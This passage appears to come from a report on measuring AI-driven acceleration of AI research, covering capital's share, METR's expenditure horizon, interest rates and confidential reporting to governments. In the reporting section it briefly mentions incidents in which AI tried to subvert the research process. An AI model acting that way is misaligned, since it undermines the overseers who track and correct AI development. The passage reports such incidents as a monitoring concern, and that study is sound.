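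Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring what the loop produces, since a software-only takeoff depends on better algorithms. But some algorithms save more computing at larger scales. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs about 30 times larger. A company that bought more chips could therefore report a big efficiency gain without inventing anything. Efficiency can also improve while the best score stays the same, if models need less and less computing to reach 50% on a test but never get past 75%.

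All five measures could also miss the most important step. Suppose AI does everything except set the direction of research, and people are the bottleneck. If AI then learns to set the direction, research could accelerate enormously, but headcount, time and spending might hardly change because people were already doing so little of the work.

### When computing rises from 60% to 90% of spending

Capital's share is the easiest of the five to calculate:

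capital's share = computing costs for research / total research spending × 100.

If a company spends $600 million on computing for research and $400 million on staff and everything else, computing makes up 60% of its spending. The table shows four ways that share could rise to 90% over a few years.

| What changed | Computing | Staff and other costs | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $600 million | $400 million | 60% |
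| AI replaces most researchers | $900 million | $100 million | 90% |
| The company builds larger clusters and keeps its staff | $3,600 million | $400 million | 90% |
| Staff become much cheaper | $600 million | $67 million | 90% |
| Staff costs halve and clusters triple in cost | $1,800 million | $200 million | 90% |

In every case the ratio of computing to other costs has risen sixfold, from 1.5 to 9. Capital's share depends only on that ratio, so the same rise could come from automation, cheaper staff or larger clusters. Staff costs would have to fall 83% to explain it alone, which is far-fetched, but larger clusters are a serious alternative to automation as an explanation. Anthropic's total computing bill, including the cost of serving customers, grew about ninetyfold between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026.

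The share can also stay constant during a loop. If AI makes researchers so productive that their pay doubles, and the company also doubles its spending on computing to run more AI researchers, a 60% share remains 60%.

The share is easier to interpret alongside the split of computing. If AI has replaced researchers, much of the computing should be running AI agents for the company's own projects. If the company has just built larger clusters, the extra money should be going into training runs. Headcount would then show whether people had left or had only become cheaper to employ.

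### The expenditure horizon

All of these measures depend on figures that companies mostly keep to themselves. METR's expenditure horizon is a test that outsiders can run. It gives people and AI agents the same budget for a hard optimisation problem and asks who makes more progress. In trials so far, agents have tended to do better on small budgets and people on large ones, because agents find the easy improvements and then stall. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well. METR defines it as

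expenditure horizon = the largest x for which agent's score(x) ≥ people's score(x),

where x is the amount spent.

METR's first trial used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI judge estimate the work behind each record. METR concluded that people need about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

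The agents started from a record set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of chips. METR then re-ran the agents' solutions because training times vary by chance, so a lucky run can look like progress.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon, at $3,300. It achieved an improvement of about 1.3%, which is what people would be expected to achieve for that money, but people did better on larger budgets. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve the record, but their gains disappeared when METR checked them. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". METR considers the agents' contribution small because it estimates that people have put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest.

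These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000. The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage because their costs included experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of the total for most agents, while METR ignored the contestants' modest spending on chips. METR believes cheaper experiments wouldn't have changed the horizons dramatically.

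The results are also out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the trial left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which were all available by the time the results were published. Later models have planned experiments more efficiently than human experts on TasteVal, although those problems were less heavily optimised than NanoGPT.

A research feedback loop should lengthen the horizon, the budget at which people and agents perform equally well. Just before agents overtake people, however, the performance lines for the two have nearly the same slope, so a tiny change in either can move the crossing point by thousands of dollars. Once agents do better on every budget, there is no crossing point. METR says that if this happened across frontier AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions. A simpler ratio, the cost of reaching a given score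 with people divided by the cost with AI, would still work at that stage.

The expenditure horizon avoids the mismatch between research and traded services because it measures research work directly and in dollars. But NanoGPT is tiny compared with a frontier model, and the problem has a clear score, which much research lacks. Outsiders can test only the models that a company gives them, so if the company keeps its best models for internal use, the horizon misses them, as market prices do.

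### Interest rates

Interest rates could reflect a coming takeoff without any overlap of skills. A bond's price depends on how much people want money later compared with now, and that depends on what they expect AI to do to the world, whether it begins with research or with customer support. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that either a boom or a catastrophe would raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be dead have as little reason to save as people who expect to be rich. A simple version of the standard theory is

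real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of an extreme outcome − an allowance for uncertainty.

Here γ measures how quickly the value people place on extra money falls as they get richer, and an extreme outcome is one that makes money worthless, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. If γ is 2 and expected growth rises from 2% to 11%, the interest rate should rise by 18 percentage points. In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low and concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating it.

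The main objection is that AI could lower interest rates while making the economy grow faster. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The simple theory assumes that everyone benefits from the growth. If most of the gains go to shareholders, people who buy safe bonds may expect to be poorer and so save more.

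*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall came around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. Rates did not rise around disappointing releases.

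Taken literally, the simple theory implies that the average release made investors expect annual growth to be about 0.05 percentage points lower, or an extreme outcome to be about 0.1 percentage points less likely each year. Either would be an odd response to good news about AI. Maresca's explanation fits the direction better, and Andrews and Farboodi mention two others: AI may enrich wealthy people who save a lot, or it may improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

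Their results suggest that investors take transformative AI seriously, but also that interest rates are a poor warning sign of a feedback loop. Stanford's Takeoff Tracker counts rising rates as a sign of transformation, but rates in bond markets have tended to fall in response to promising AI news. An observer who doesn't know which direction to expect can't learn much from a rise or a fall.

### Reporting to governments in confidence

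Companies have the most reason to hide the most useful measures. If a company published how it splits its computing, rivals would learn how much it has and how productively it does research. In 2024, many companies stopped publishing how much computing they used for pretraining. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. They suggest starting with the split of computing, capital's share, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI tried to subvert the research process.

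In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in AI ability is how much AI is speeding up AI research. They think AI companies could report this far more reliably than outsiders could infer it from indirect signals. They suggest an industry agreement or an information-sharing system run with the government's help, because a company that reports alone may help its rivals or attract regulators.

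Existing laws require some relevant disclosures, but not monthly figures for how much AI a company's researchers use. California requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and the EU requires some disclosure of the computing used in training.

Publishing only totals can still reveal individual companies' figures. If only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. With four or five, a company may be able to work out a large rival's figure by guessing the smaller ones'. Governments might have to keep even the totals private, or publish them after a delay, which would make them less useful as a public warning.

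A government would also need a way to check the figures, because a company that fears regulation has a reason to understate its automation. Independent evaluators could do some of the checking. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic already worked roughly this way, since METR saw evidence that the public version left out.

The definitions would need to be just as precise. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. By Anthropic's ratings in August 2026, AI led the work in 26% of the company's research and development and did at least large parts of the task in more than 90%. Anthropic was about halfway to the threshold if "substantially" means leading the work, but far past it if doing large parts of the task is enough.

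Reports would also have to be frequent. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI develops quickly, and even quarterly reports could miss an eleven-week takeoff.
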